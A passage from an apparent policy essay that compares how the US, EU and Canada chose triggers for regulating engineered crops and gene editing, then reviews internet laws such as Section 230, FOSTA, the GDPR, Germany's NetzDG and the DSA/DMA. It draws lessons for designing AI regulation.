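Genetic engineering changes an organism's DNA directly, for example by inserting a gene from another species. Scientists in California first did this with bacteria in the early 1970s, and by 1996 American and Canadian farmers were growing engineered crops commercially. The United States, Canada and the European Union had the same science and could buy many of the same seeds, but each chose a different trigger for official review. Because of this, comparing them may show how much the trigger matters in a way that studying a single country cannot.

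### Rules for laboratories

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked their colleagues to halt some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that harmful bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics. About 150 molecular biologists met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on terms for resuming the work, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

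Later that year, Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that drew heavily on the Asilomar terms. The guidelines assigned each kind of experiment a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to a sealed facility, and prohibited a few experiments. These were developer-level rules, because they applied regardless of what the scientist hoped to do with the result. NIH enforced them through its grants, so a university that ignored them risked losing its funding.

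NIH funded most recombinant DNA research but not all of it, as Fredrickson explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. Companies that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could bind everyone. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills over two years, but their supporters disagreed over whether a federal law should stop towns from setting stricter rules, as American politicians now do over AI. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and none passed. The government instead asked agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use their existing powers to apply the guidelines to companies.

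The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows how much could depend on a technical detail of the guidelines. According to Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), a Harvard team took its experiments to a military laboratory in England in 1978 because the guidelines required the highest containment for a gene copied from human cells. Genentech, a Californian startup, built its insulin gene from synthetic DNA, which the guidelines restricted far less. Both teams were trying to make the same protein in the same species of bacterium, and Genentech did it first.

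The guidelines were also hard to correct at first. Fredrickson writes that they needed revision within six months, partly because the drafters had consulted too few experts on infection, but NIH had set no procedure for changing them. The revision took until January 1979. It exempted many experiments and let NIH keep adjusting the rules or even abolish them. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to this research. That remained true as NIH relaxed the rules, so the experiments were probably much less dangerous than people had feared. We can therefore learn little from this record about how many accidents the original containment prevented.

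Some cities passed their own rules without waiting for Congress. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a citizens' board met twice a week through the autumn of 1976. The ordinance that followed went beyond the NIH guidelines by creating a local biohazards committee and requiring regular inspections. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue in *We've Been Here Before* that these clear rules helped the city become a centre of biotechnology. Companies would probably have gathered around Harvard and MIT anyway, but the ordinance evidently did not drive them away.

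Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that scientists' self-policing is never enough. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, studied the first NIH guidelines and concluded that scientists can regulate themselves. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because scientists wrote most of the guidelines while a government agency controlled their funding. Governments have less financial power over frontier AI developers, which get their money mainly from investors and customers.

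### Three triggers for a crop

Asilomar dealt with research, and standards for the industry's products came later, as OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* points out. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which assigned each kind of product to an existing agency. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) would regulate plants that might harm other plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pesticides, including any that a plant makes for itself, and the FDA food.

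This framework is close to what many people now recommend for AI, but it still regulated developers. The company that creates the seed has to produce the safety data and apply for approval, whichever agency is in charge. The framework is therefore evidence about dividing a technology among regulators, but offers little evidence about regulating users instead of developers.

USDA's trigger for review also depended partly on how a plant was engineered, despite the framework's emphasis on products. Under its 1987 rules, an engineered plant needed review if it contained DNA from a plant pest or if the developer had used a plant pest to insert new DNA. Most early engineered crops met this test because developers often used *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes plant tumours, to carry new genes into the plant. The FDA adopted a voluntary consultation process for engineered food crops in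 1992.

The European Union regulates organisms according to the technique used to alter them. Since 1990 its law has covered organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. It exempts plants produced by older forms of mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and keep the useful ones. The European Food Safety Authority assesses each engineered crop, and then national governments vote on whether to approve it. They often fail to reach a large enough majority for or against, which leaves the decision to the European Commission.

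Canada requires authorisation for "plants with novel traits", which are plants with a trait that is new to their species in Canada and that could affect the environment. The rule applies however the trait was introduced, so even conventional crossing can lead to a review.

### Two herbicide-tolerant crops

Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybean contains a bacterial gene that lets it survive glyphosate, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. USDA received Monsanto's petition in September 1993 and cleared the plant in May 1994. Canada required authorisation because glyphosate tolerance was new to soybeans there, and granted it in 1995 and 1996. In April 1996 the EU allowed companies to import and process the beans, but it has never authorised farmers to grow them.

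Some canola plants tolerate another group of herbicides, the imidazolinones, because of mutations that breeders induced with chemicals. For farmers, this canola works much like the soybean, and relying too heavily on one herbicide with either crop can encourage resistant weeds. Only Canada reviewed both crops as new kinds of plant.

| Jurisdiction | Roundup Ready soybean (inserted gene) | Imidazolinone-tolerant canola (induced mutation) |
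|---|---|---|
| United States | USDA review because of plant-pest DNA; voluntary FDA consultation | No USDA biotechnology review |
| European Union | Full authorisation as a genetically modified organism; imports only | Exempt from the law on genetically modified organisms |
| Canada | Review because the trait is novel | Review because the trait is novel |

Canada's approach can put a conventional breeder through a review that a competitor across the border avoids. What counts as "novel" is also debatable, and breeders often had to ask officials whether a plant qualified. In 2022 and 2023 Canadian regulators published guidance explaining that gene editing does not by itself make a plant novel.

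### Approvals, delays and costs

The United States and Canada plant far more land with engineered crops than the EU does. The International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-biotech Applications, which promotes these crops, counted 71.5 million hectares in the United States in 2019 and 12.5 million in Canada. The EU had about 112,000 hectares, nearly all in Spain, and all planted with an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998. USDA has cleared more than a hundred engineered plants for growing. The EU has authorised dozens for import, and European livestock eat large amounts of engineered soy from the Americas.

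Approval times differed less, and the EU's were unexpectedly shorter. Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2017) found that approval took an average of 1,763 days in the EU, or just under five years, and 2,467 days in the United States from 1998 to 2015, or nearly seven. But the American figure includes years of field trials, while the European one starts with the application, which was usually for imports, so the comparison does not show that a European developer could bring a crop to farmers sooner.

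Estimates of compliance costs vary with what they include. Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford (2007) put the cost of regulatory approval for a new maize trait at roughly $6 million to $15 million across the main markets. A 2011 survey for CropLife International, the industry's trade association, put it at $35 million of the $136 million needed to discover, develop and authorise a trait. Companies supplied the figures for both studies, and neither isolates the cost of any one country's regulatory trigger. A firm that wants to sell seed to exporting farmers needs approval in the countries that buy their crops, so a strict importing country raises costs for developers in other countries too.

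Large fixed costs favour crops with large markets. Suppose a developer earns $5 an acre each year from a trait that cost $35 million to get through regulation. If farmers use it on nine million acres, about a tenth of American maize, the developer recovers that money in less than a year. For a vegetable grown on 100,000 acres, it would take 70 years even if every grower bought the seed. Universities have brought few engineered crops to market, but one of them, a virus-resistant papaya, rescued Hawaii's papaya growers in the late 1990s.

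A similar fixed cost for AI would be less of a burden for a general-purpose model with millions of customers than for a specialised tool for a rare disease. This is an argument for exempting products with small markets from expensive developer-level rules, though those products are not necessarily safe.

### Why the comparison cannot isolate the law

Public opinion in Europe turned against engineered food just as the crops arrived. In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of official reassurance about beef. By 1999 several British supermarket chains had removed engineered ingredients from their own products, though no law required it. A coalition of the crops' opponents, which is suing to stop the EU's latest reform, also says that Europe has grown almost none of them because of opposition from consumers and the market,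 according to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*.

Fear of losing export sales can stop a crop before regulators decide. Monsanto shelved its Roundup Ready wheat in 2004 while American and Canadian officials were still reviewing it, largely because farmers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse their grain. The most successful engineered traits are also less useful in Europe, which has smaller farms and grows less soy, because they save labour in very large fields of maize, soy, cotton and canola.

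Romania comes closest to a test of the law itself. Its farmers grew Roundup Ready soybeans on more than 100,000 hectares in 2006 and had to stop when the country joined the EU in 2007. Within two years the area under soy of any kind had fallen by about three-quarters. The same farmers were growing crops on the same land, so the law probably had a large effect. But Romania also had a severe drought in 2007, and EU membership changed which crops earned subsidies.

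Canada and the United States resemble each other much more than either resembles Europe, and their farmers adopted the same main crops despite their countries' different triggers. This suggests that the trigger affected planting less than what happened after it did. The EU's trigger determined which crops needed authorisation, but divided governments and hostile shoppers did much to keep those crops out of fields. A country could combine a technique-based trigger with quick approvals, or Canada's trigger with very slow ones.

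### Harm, and rules that farmers had to follow

*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by the American National Academies, found no substantiated evidence that engineered foods were riskier to health than conventional ones. It also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada with those in western Europe, where people had eaten much less engineered food, and found no differences in cancer, obesity, kidney disease or allergies attributable to the crops. National trends would not reveal a small effect, but they make a large one unlikely.

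The Academies did find that resistant weeds were a serious agricultural problem. Many farmers sprayed glyphosate year after year, which killed the susceptible weeds and let the resistant ones spread. Approving each seed did little to prevent this, because the damage came from how thousands of farmers used the seeds. Canada asks developers for a plan to manage herbicide tolerance, but resistant weeds have spread there too.

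The best-known attempt to restrict a crop by its use failed. In 1998 the EPA allowed Aventis's predecessor to sell StarLink, an insect-resistant maize, for animal feed and industrial uses but not for human food, because scientists could not rule out that its protein caused allergies. Farmers and grain merchants mixed it with other maize. In 2000 campaigners found traces in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products, although StarLink grew on less than 1% of American maize land. The Centers for Disease Control tested 28 people who reported reactions and found no evidence that the protein was responsible. The EPA then stopped approving crops for feed alone.

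StarLink shows how hard it can be to enforce a rule that permits a general-purpose product for some uses and forbids it for others when all of them share a supply chain. A condition such as "for research only" would be just as hard to enforce on an AI model once its weights were public.

A rule for users worked better after regulators built it into the product. Insects that feed on insect-resistant maize can evolve resistance, so the EPA required farmers to plant part of their land, often 20%, with ordinary maize as a refuge where susceptible insects could survive and breed. Seed companies had to write this duty into their contracts and survey their customers. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, found in 2009 that the share of farmers planting a large enough refuge had fallen from about 90% to less than 80%. From 2010 the EPA approved bags in which the company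 had mixed ordinary and engineered seed, so farmers complied simply by planting it. The mixture has a weakness, because larvae can crawl between plants and survive a small dose of the toxin.

### Gaps between the agencies

Existing statutes did not fit every new product. Scotts, a lawn-care company, developed a creeping bentgrass for golf courses that tolerated the herbicide glyphosate. USDA regulated the grass because it contained DNA from plant pests. It escaped from trial fields in Oregon, and Scotts agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty in 2007. The company then made a glyphosate-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass, using a device that shoots DNA into cells and no material from plant pests. In 2011 USDA decided that its rules therefore did not cover the bluegrass, even though it had the same trait as the bentgrass and could also spread.

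Animals fitted the existing regulatory categories even less well. The FDA treated the added DNA in a fast-growing salmon as a "new animal drug" and approved the fish in 2015, about 20 years after the developer first approached the agency. The FDA also regulated engineered mosquitoes until 2017, when the government decided that those meant to reduce the mosquito population are pesticides and that the EPA should regulate them.

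Other products face several reviews. For insect-resistant maize, the USDA reviews the plant, the EPA reviews the toxin it makes, and the FDA reviews the food. Each agency asks somewhat different questions, so the reviews are not all duplication, but the developer has to deal with three procedures and timetables.

The White House updated the framework in 1992 and 2017, and USDA proposed new crop rules in 2008 and 2017 but withdrew both. It adopted a rule in 2020, after nearly 15 years of proposals, according to Daily Intake's *Federal Court Vacates APHIS GMO Movement Rule* (2025). Dividing biotechnology among existing agencies in 1986 spared Congress from writing a new law, but the agencies could act only under statutes written for weeds, drugs and pesticides.

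### Gene editing in Europe

Gene editing made the choice of trigger much more important. Tools such as CRISPR, which scientists adapted for gene editing in 2012, can change a plant's DNA at a chosen place without leaving any foreign DNA. The resulting plant may be identical to one a breeder could have produced by crossing plants, or by irradiating seeds and selecting a useful mutation.

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 directive's exemption for mutagenesis did not cover techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since the directive was adopted. A plant with one deliberate edit therefore needed full authorisation, even though a plant with many unknown mutations from radiation was exempt. Because the directive's requirements depended on the technique used, the court had to decide which techniques the legislators had meant to exempt.

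The European Commission concluded in a 2021 study that the EU's law on genetically modified organisms was unfit for gene-edited plants, partly because it was hard to enforce. Laboratories can usually detect a gene from another species, but they cannot tell whether the same DNA change came from editing, breeding or natural mutation. An inspector checking a grain shipment would have to rely on the breeder's records.

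The new law, the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants count as equivalent to conventional ones and escape the older legislation once officials have verified their status. The main limits are numerical:

- An edit may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, or delete any number.
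- Each protein-coding sequence may contain up to three such edits.
- The plant may contain up to 20 modifications for each copy of its basic set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, which has six copies, may contain three times as many as a plant with two.

Longer insertions are allowed if the DNA already exists in plants that breeders could cross with the crop and the insertion does not disrupt the plant's own genes in certain ways. Other edited plants fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Plants with genes inserted from unrelated species stay under the old law.

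A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide cannot qualify for category 1, however small the edit. According to the regulation's preamble, herbicide-tolerant crops can encourage resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". By that reasoning, the EU should also review herbicide-tolerant plants made by older mutagenesis, such as the canola, but they remain exempt. The new law includes a trait trigger like Canada's, but the technique used still determines whether officials examine a plant at all.

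The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. Until then, ten years after the court's ruling, breeders remain under the old law. The Commission expects to adopt the detailed rules for verifying category 1 plants in early 2028. The reform leaves out edited farm animals and microorganisms, for which the EU still has no separate pathway, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*.

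Opponents want the courts to annul it before then. Slovakia has sued the European Parliament and the Council, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against engineered crops. In *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), ARGE Gentechnik-frei, which represents Austrian producers of food without genetic engineering, urges Austria to support the case. These producers will find it harder to keep edited plants out of their products because most of the new crops will be exempt from the old rules on labelling and tracing. Bags of category 1 seed must still carry a label, but food made from the crop need not.

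Eight companies and four farming associations have brought another case. According to taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*, their lawyer, Gerd Winter, argues that counting changed nucleotides is misleading because a small change can greatly affect how a plant functions. He is right about the biology, since changing a single nucleotide can make some plants tolerate a herbicide. Supporters of the law can answer that conventional breeding also produces such changes and that regulators have accepted the risk for decades. The count is meant to identify plants that breeding could have produced, so it is a guide to danger only to the extent that conventional plants are safe.

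### Gene editing in the United States

USDA's 2020 rule used a similar idea. It exempted engineered plants whose modifications conventional breeding could also achieve, as Mondaq's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms* explains. For other plants, the agency would consider the trait and how it worked instead of whether the DNA came from a pest. This would have closed the gap that let the bluegrass avoid regulation, while exempting many simple edits.

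Farm, food-safety and environmental groups sued in 2021, complaining that developers would no longer need USDA's approval before testing many plants outdoors or selling them (Hogan Lovells, *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture*). On 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato struck down the rule as arbitrary and capricious (Bloomberg Law, *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court*, 2024). He rejected the groups' claim that the statute required USDA to use its separate powers over harmful weeds. But he found that the agency had failed to analyse conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption for changes that breeding could achieve (Beveridge & Diamond, *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*).

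The judge did not apply his decision retroactively, because USDA had already exempted at least 99 plants. Those plants stayed exempt, while a competitor with an equivalent plant had to wait for the old procedures to resume. APHIS, the part of USDA that reviews engineered plants, restarted them between January and March 2025, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. The old test for plant-pest DNA also returned. Many edited plants pass it easily because they contain no such DNA, so the annulment did not bring all edited plants under review.

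### What this implies for AI triggers

Training-computation thresholds for AI, like the EU's old crop trigger, depend on how a product was made, so they share its two main problems. New methods can make the trigger a poor guide to risk, as reasoning models did with the computation threshold, and inspectors may be unable to check it from the product alone. Someone who downloads a model's weights can measure its size and test its abilities but cannot determine how much computation was used to train it. A regulator would need records from the developer or its cloud provider.

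The EU addressed the first problem by adding a short list of worrying traits to its numerical limits. An AI law could similarly use computation to select models for an initial review, and also review smaller models that show a listed capability, such as helping to make a weapon. The American ruling suggests that officials who choose a technical threshold should also publish their evidence that it tracks risk and respond to contrary evidence. Otherwise, a court may strike down the threshold after companies have planned around it.

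Applied to AI, Canada's novelty trigger would cover a new capability however the developer had produced it, without counting operations. The trigger works for plants partly because breeders usually know which trait they want and can observe it in a field. AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it, and sometimes only after customers have found out, so the trigger would require tests before anyone knew whether the rule applied. Canada also compares a plant with those already growing there, so a trait does not stay novel. That makes sense if the first review showed that the trait was safe, but a second AI model that could help with a cyberattack would not be safer just because another model already could.

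Crops also change more slowly than AI. Developing an engineered crop took about 13 years in the CropLife survey, so a two-year review is a small part of that time, and farmers may then grow the crop for decades. A two-year review of an AI model would last longer than the model's commercial life. But a hosted model is easier to correct than a crop such as Scotts' bentgrass, which was still growing wild in Oregon more than a decade after it escaped.

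## Internet platforms: what happened when the law changed

Perault's main example of light regulation succeeding is the American internet, which grew after Congress left most of its makers alone in the 1990s. Legislatures have since changed several internet rules on known dates, so researchers can compare what companies and users did before and after. Most of these rules concern platforms, which are services such as YouTube or eBay that mostly offer material supplied by others. The company usually builds and runs its own platform, so it is both developer and operator.

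### Section 230

Two early court cases gave online services a reason not to remove offensive posts. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe like a bookshop and held that it was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had not read. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, because it screened some messages and so resembled a publisher.

Congress reversed the second ruling the next year. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. A service can also remove material it considers objectionable without losing this protection. In 1997 an appeals court extended the protection to cases where the victim had told the company that a post was false. Section 230 has never protected services from federal criminal charges or copyright claims.

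Section 230 is close to a pure use-level rule for speech. The victim of a lie can sue its author, but usually not the platform. Calabresi's test would often make the platform liable instead, because the author may be anonymous or abroad while the platform can delete the post in seconds. But a platform cannot check the truth of millions of posts. If it were liable for every harmful post it left up but not for lawful posts it took down, it would delete a great deal of lawful speech.

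### Privacy law, one industry at a time

The United States has no general federal law on what companies may do with personal data. In 1973 a federal advisory committee proposed principles for all computerised records, including a ban on secret databases and a right for people to see and correct their own records. As Ramzanali and Lenhart recount, Congress applied these principles to federal agencies in 1974 but not to companies. It then passed narrower laws, often after a scandal. A 1978 law on bank records, for example, limited which records federal agencies could obtain but not what banks could do with them.

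Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 in response to one such scandal. A Washington newspaper had published the video rental history of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Takes Up VPPA Case With Major Implications For Digital Advertising*. The act forbids a "video tape service provider" to knowingly disclose a consumer's viewing without consent. A customer who wins in court can recover $2,500 without proving a financial loss.

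Most video shops have closed, and lawyers now use the act against websites. Michael Salazar signed up for an email newsletter from 247Sports, a Paramount website, and watched videos there while logged in to Facebook. Finnegan's *Who Is A "Consumer?"* (2026) summarises Salazar's claim that tracking code on the site sent Facebook his identity and a list of what he had watched. The act protects any "renter, purchaser, or subscriber of goods or services" from a video provider, and the courts disagree about whether a newsletter counts. Two federal appeals courts have read "goods or services" to cover anything the provider offers, and two have limited it to audiovisual products. Congress amended the act in 2012 to allow consent online but did not change this definition.

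The Supreme Court heard Salazar's case on 14 October 2026 and had yet to rule a month later. Steptoe's *Supreme Court Poised To Shape The Video Privacy Protection Act* (2026) reports that Justice Kavanaugh asked why the broad reading would not cover Chick-fil-A, a chicken restaurant chain that also has videos online. If 100,000 visitors to one website each won $2,500, the company would owe $250 million, however little harm they had suffered.

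The act is therefore too broad in some places and too narrow in others. A restaurant might have to defend itself in court over a few videos, while a news site can share a list of the articles someone reads without breaking this law, even if the list reveals an illness or a political opinion. Health privacy has a similar gap that already affects AI. The federal health privacy law applies to a hospital when a patient describes her symptoms there, but generally not to a chatbot company when she types the same description at home.

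Ramzanali and Lenhart call the accumulation of such gaps "regulatory debt", after "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that make every later change harder. Governments incur regulatory debt when they stretch laws written for other industries over a new technology instead of passing suitable ones. AI adds to the debt, they argue, because Congress has not properly regulated the web and data brokers that supply developers' training data, or the search engines and app stores through which people reach the models. They want a new expert agency with powers over safety testing, competition and data protection.

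Salazar's case supports their diagnosis more than their remedy, because a broad law can also go wrong. The best evidence of that comes from Europe.

### How a change in law can serve as an experiment

Suppose hateful posts fall from 100 to 80 in every 100,000 after a country passes a law against them. In a neighbouring country without the law, they fall from 100 to 90. This suggests that half of the first country's drop would have happened anyway, so the law's estimated effect is a fall of 10 in every 100,000. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

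Comparing a country that changed its law with a neighbour that did not assumes that both would have followed the same path without the law, and that the law did not affect the neighbour. The second assumption often fails online, because a company may find it easier to change its service everywhere than to run a separate version for one country. The comparison then understates the law's effect.

### The American exception for sex trafficking

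In April 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, the first major exception to Section 230. The law made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with up to 25 years in prison if the operator also recklessly contributed to sex trafficking. It also removed Section 230's protection against some state prosecutions and some lawsuits by victims. Supporters wanted the law mainly to close Backpage, then the largest American website for advertising commercial sex.

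Federal agents seized Backpage on 6 April, five days before FOSTA became law. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, says the timing makes it impossible to attribute later changes in the market to one event or the other. Many site owners moved their servers and domain registrations abroad, and no single site replaced Backpage. Investigators then found it harder to gather tips and evidence.

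Prosecutors rarely charged anyone with the new crime. GAO counted at least 11 federal cases from 2014 to 2020 against people who controlled such sites, and only one included a FOSTA charge. The libertarian magazine Reason points out that five of the six cases begun after the law passed did not use it. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was still new and that older statutes, such as those on racketeering and money laundering, worked well. By March 2021 no victim had won damages under the new provision, and a court had dismissed the only claim.

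Lawful websites reacted faster than prosecutors did. Craigslist closed its entire personal ads section in March 2018, after Congress passed the bill but before the president signed it. Sex workers said that losing such sites made them poorer, and also less safe because they had used the sites to screen clients. For *Erased* (2020), Blunt and Wolf surveyed about 100 sex workers online. Nearly three-quarters reported greater economic instability, and about a third reported more violence from clients. People who had suffered were more likely to answer the survey, and many were describing the loss of Backpage as much as the effect of the law. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) presented GAO's findings as support for those who had warned of such harm.

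The law may have deterred people who were never charged, so the small number of prosecutions does not prove that it was useless. GAO also examined only the new crime, not the lawsuits that victims have brought against platforms under an older trafficking statute since FOSTA lifted part of the legal shield. But neither GAO nor anyone else has shown that FOSTA reduced trafficking. There is reason to doubt that it did, because when Craigslist dropped its "adult" section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, buyers and sellers moved to Backpage.

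### Europe's data protection law

Unlike American privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers nearly every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, whatever the industry. Each needs a legal basis for using the data, such as consent, and can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. The main duties fall on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A shop that puts an advertising company's tracking code on its website therefore has duties even though it didn't write the code.

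Firms collected less data under the GDPR. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) compares how much cloud storage and computing EU and American firms bought. Two years after the law took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less processing. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses records from a company that tracks visitors to travel websites. The company observed 12.5% fewer consumers after the change. Those who remained were easier to follow over time, probably because the people who opted out had previously been deleting their cookies and being counted as new visitors when they returned. Advertisers valued the remaining consumers more highly, which made up for part of the loss.

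The effect on apps appears to have been severe. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of the market, Janssen and colleagues estimate that the law reduced the long-run benefit to consumers by about a third. This estimate is much less certain than the counts, because Google's store is worldwide, which left no good comparison group of unaffected apps, and Google was changing its own requirements in the same period. The estimate also depends on how many of the missing apps would have become popular, and it leaves out the value of privacy.

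In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tested whether the GDPR affected competition by recording which outside companies more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the big ones, and a standard index of market concentration rose by 17%. In a market of four equal suppliers, one would have to grow from 25% to about 43% to cause a rise of that size. Google and Facebook gained most. The overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, but concentration stayed higher among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

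Websites had the duty, but it also affected which suppliers got their business. Similarly, a hospital that is liable for how its AI handles patients' notes may choose the largest developer because it trusts that developer's lawyers and certificates. Regulating the use of AI rather than its developers could therefore still concentrate the market among developers. The rebound by the end of 2018 suggests that this effect has limits, and perhaps also that websites relaxed once they saw that large fines were slow to come.

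### Germany's law on illegal posts

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, passed in 2017, required social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful content within seven days. These deadlines applied from January 2018. The act did not make any new kind of speech illegal. Companies could be fined up to €50 million if they repeatedly failed to handle complaints properly, and the act also required regular public reports.

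Critics expected companies to delete anything doubtful. In the first half of 2018, YouTube received about 215,000 complaints and removed 27% of the items, while Twitter received 265,000 and removed 11%. Both companies left most of the reported items up, though these rates do not show how many of the deletions were mistakes. Facebook reported only 1,704 disputed posts. It had made the official complaint form hard to find and sent most people to its ordinary reporting tool, and it did not count complaints made through that tool. In 2019 the German authorities fined it €2 million for incomplete reporting.

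Hate speech seems to have fallen in Germany after the act. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (2021), by Andres and Slivko, compared tweets about migration from Germany with those from Austria, which shares the language but was not covered by the act. The tweets from Germany became less hateful relative to the Austrian ones, while tweets on less sensitive subjects did not change. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, by Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, also examined violence and found that crimes against refugees fell by about 1% more for each additional standard deviation of far-right social media use in a town. This effect is small, since a standard deviation is a typical difference between towns, but researchers have rarely connected a platform rule to harm offline.

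The act's harm to lawful speech is harder to estimate. The Future of Free Speech, an American research centre that campaigns for free expression, reported in 2024 that more than 98% of the deleted German comments it examined on Facebook and YouTube had been legal. It could not tell which comments the platforms had removed because of the act, because companies also delete spam and insults under their own rules, and page owners delete comments they dislike.

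### Duties that grow with size

The EU has since replaced most of the German act with an EU-wide law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA keeps a European version of the liability shield, under which a service is not liable for a user's illegal post unless it knows about the post and fails to act. It also adds duties on how companies run their services, and the heaviest of these apply only to the largest services.

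A service with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess and reduce the risks it creates, including those to elections, children and public security, and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has designated 28 such services, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. It designated ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026, because ChatGPT can search the web to answer a question, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, according to *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (Southern, 2026).

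A second law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), is about competition. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses can hardly avoid. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and also runs a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Gatekeepers have to follow a fixed list of rules, including a ban on favouring their own products in search results. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated violations, as Outlook India's *Power Play* explains.

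Both laws resemble the entity-based rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for frontier AI, but they cover companies based on users and revenue instead of research spending. The Commission has also dealt with corporate structures that could make it unclear who is responsible. It addressed its decision on X, formerly Twitter, to three companies and to Elon Musk personally, because he controlled them as a single economic unit. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) traces this approach to older competition cases.

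### Fines, and what companies changed

The EU had issued three fines under the Digital Services Act by July 2026 (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*) and had fined three companies under the Digital Markets Act by October (The Business Times, *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*). The fines under both laws total €2.46 billion.

| Date | Company | Law | Fine | Main finding |
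|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500M | Kept app developers from telling customers about other ways to pay |
| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200M | Made users choose between paying and letting it combine their data for advertising |
| December 2025 | X | DSA | €120M | Misled users with its blue tick; kept poor advertising records and obstructed researchers |
| May 2026 | Temu | DSA | €200M | Failed to assess properly the risk of illegal products |
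| July 2026 | AliExpress | DSA | €550M | Failed to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products |
| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €890M | Favoured its own services in search and restricted app developers |

Apple and Meta have appealed. More decisions may follow. In November the Commission told TikTok to change its recommendation feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). On 3 December it accused Meta of doing too little about fraudulent advertisements. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports that some of the advertisements used AI to impersonate public figures. Both findings are preliminary, and the companies can still contest them.

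Reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram used to take 11 to 20 clicks. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, Meta has now made a binding promise to reduce this to two. It will also stop urging people to consult a lawyer before they report something. Germany fined Facebook over this kind of obstacle in 2019, but the improvement came only about seven years later, after a second law.

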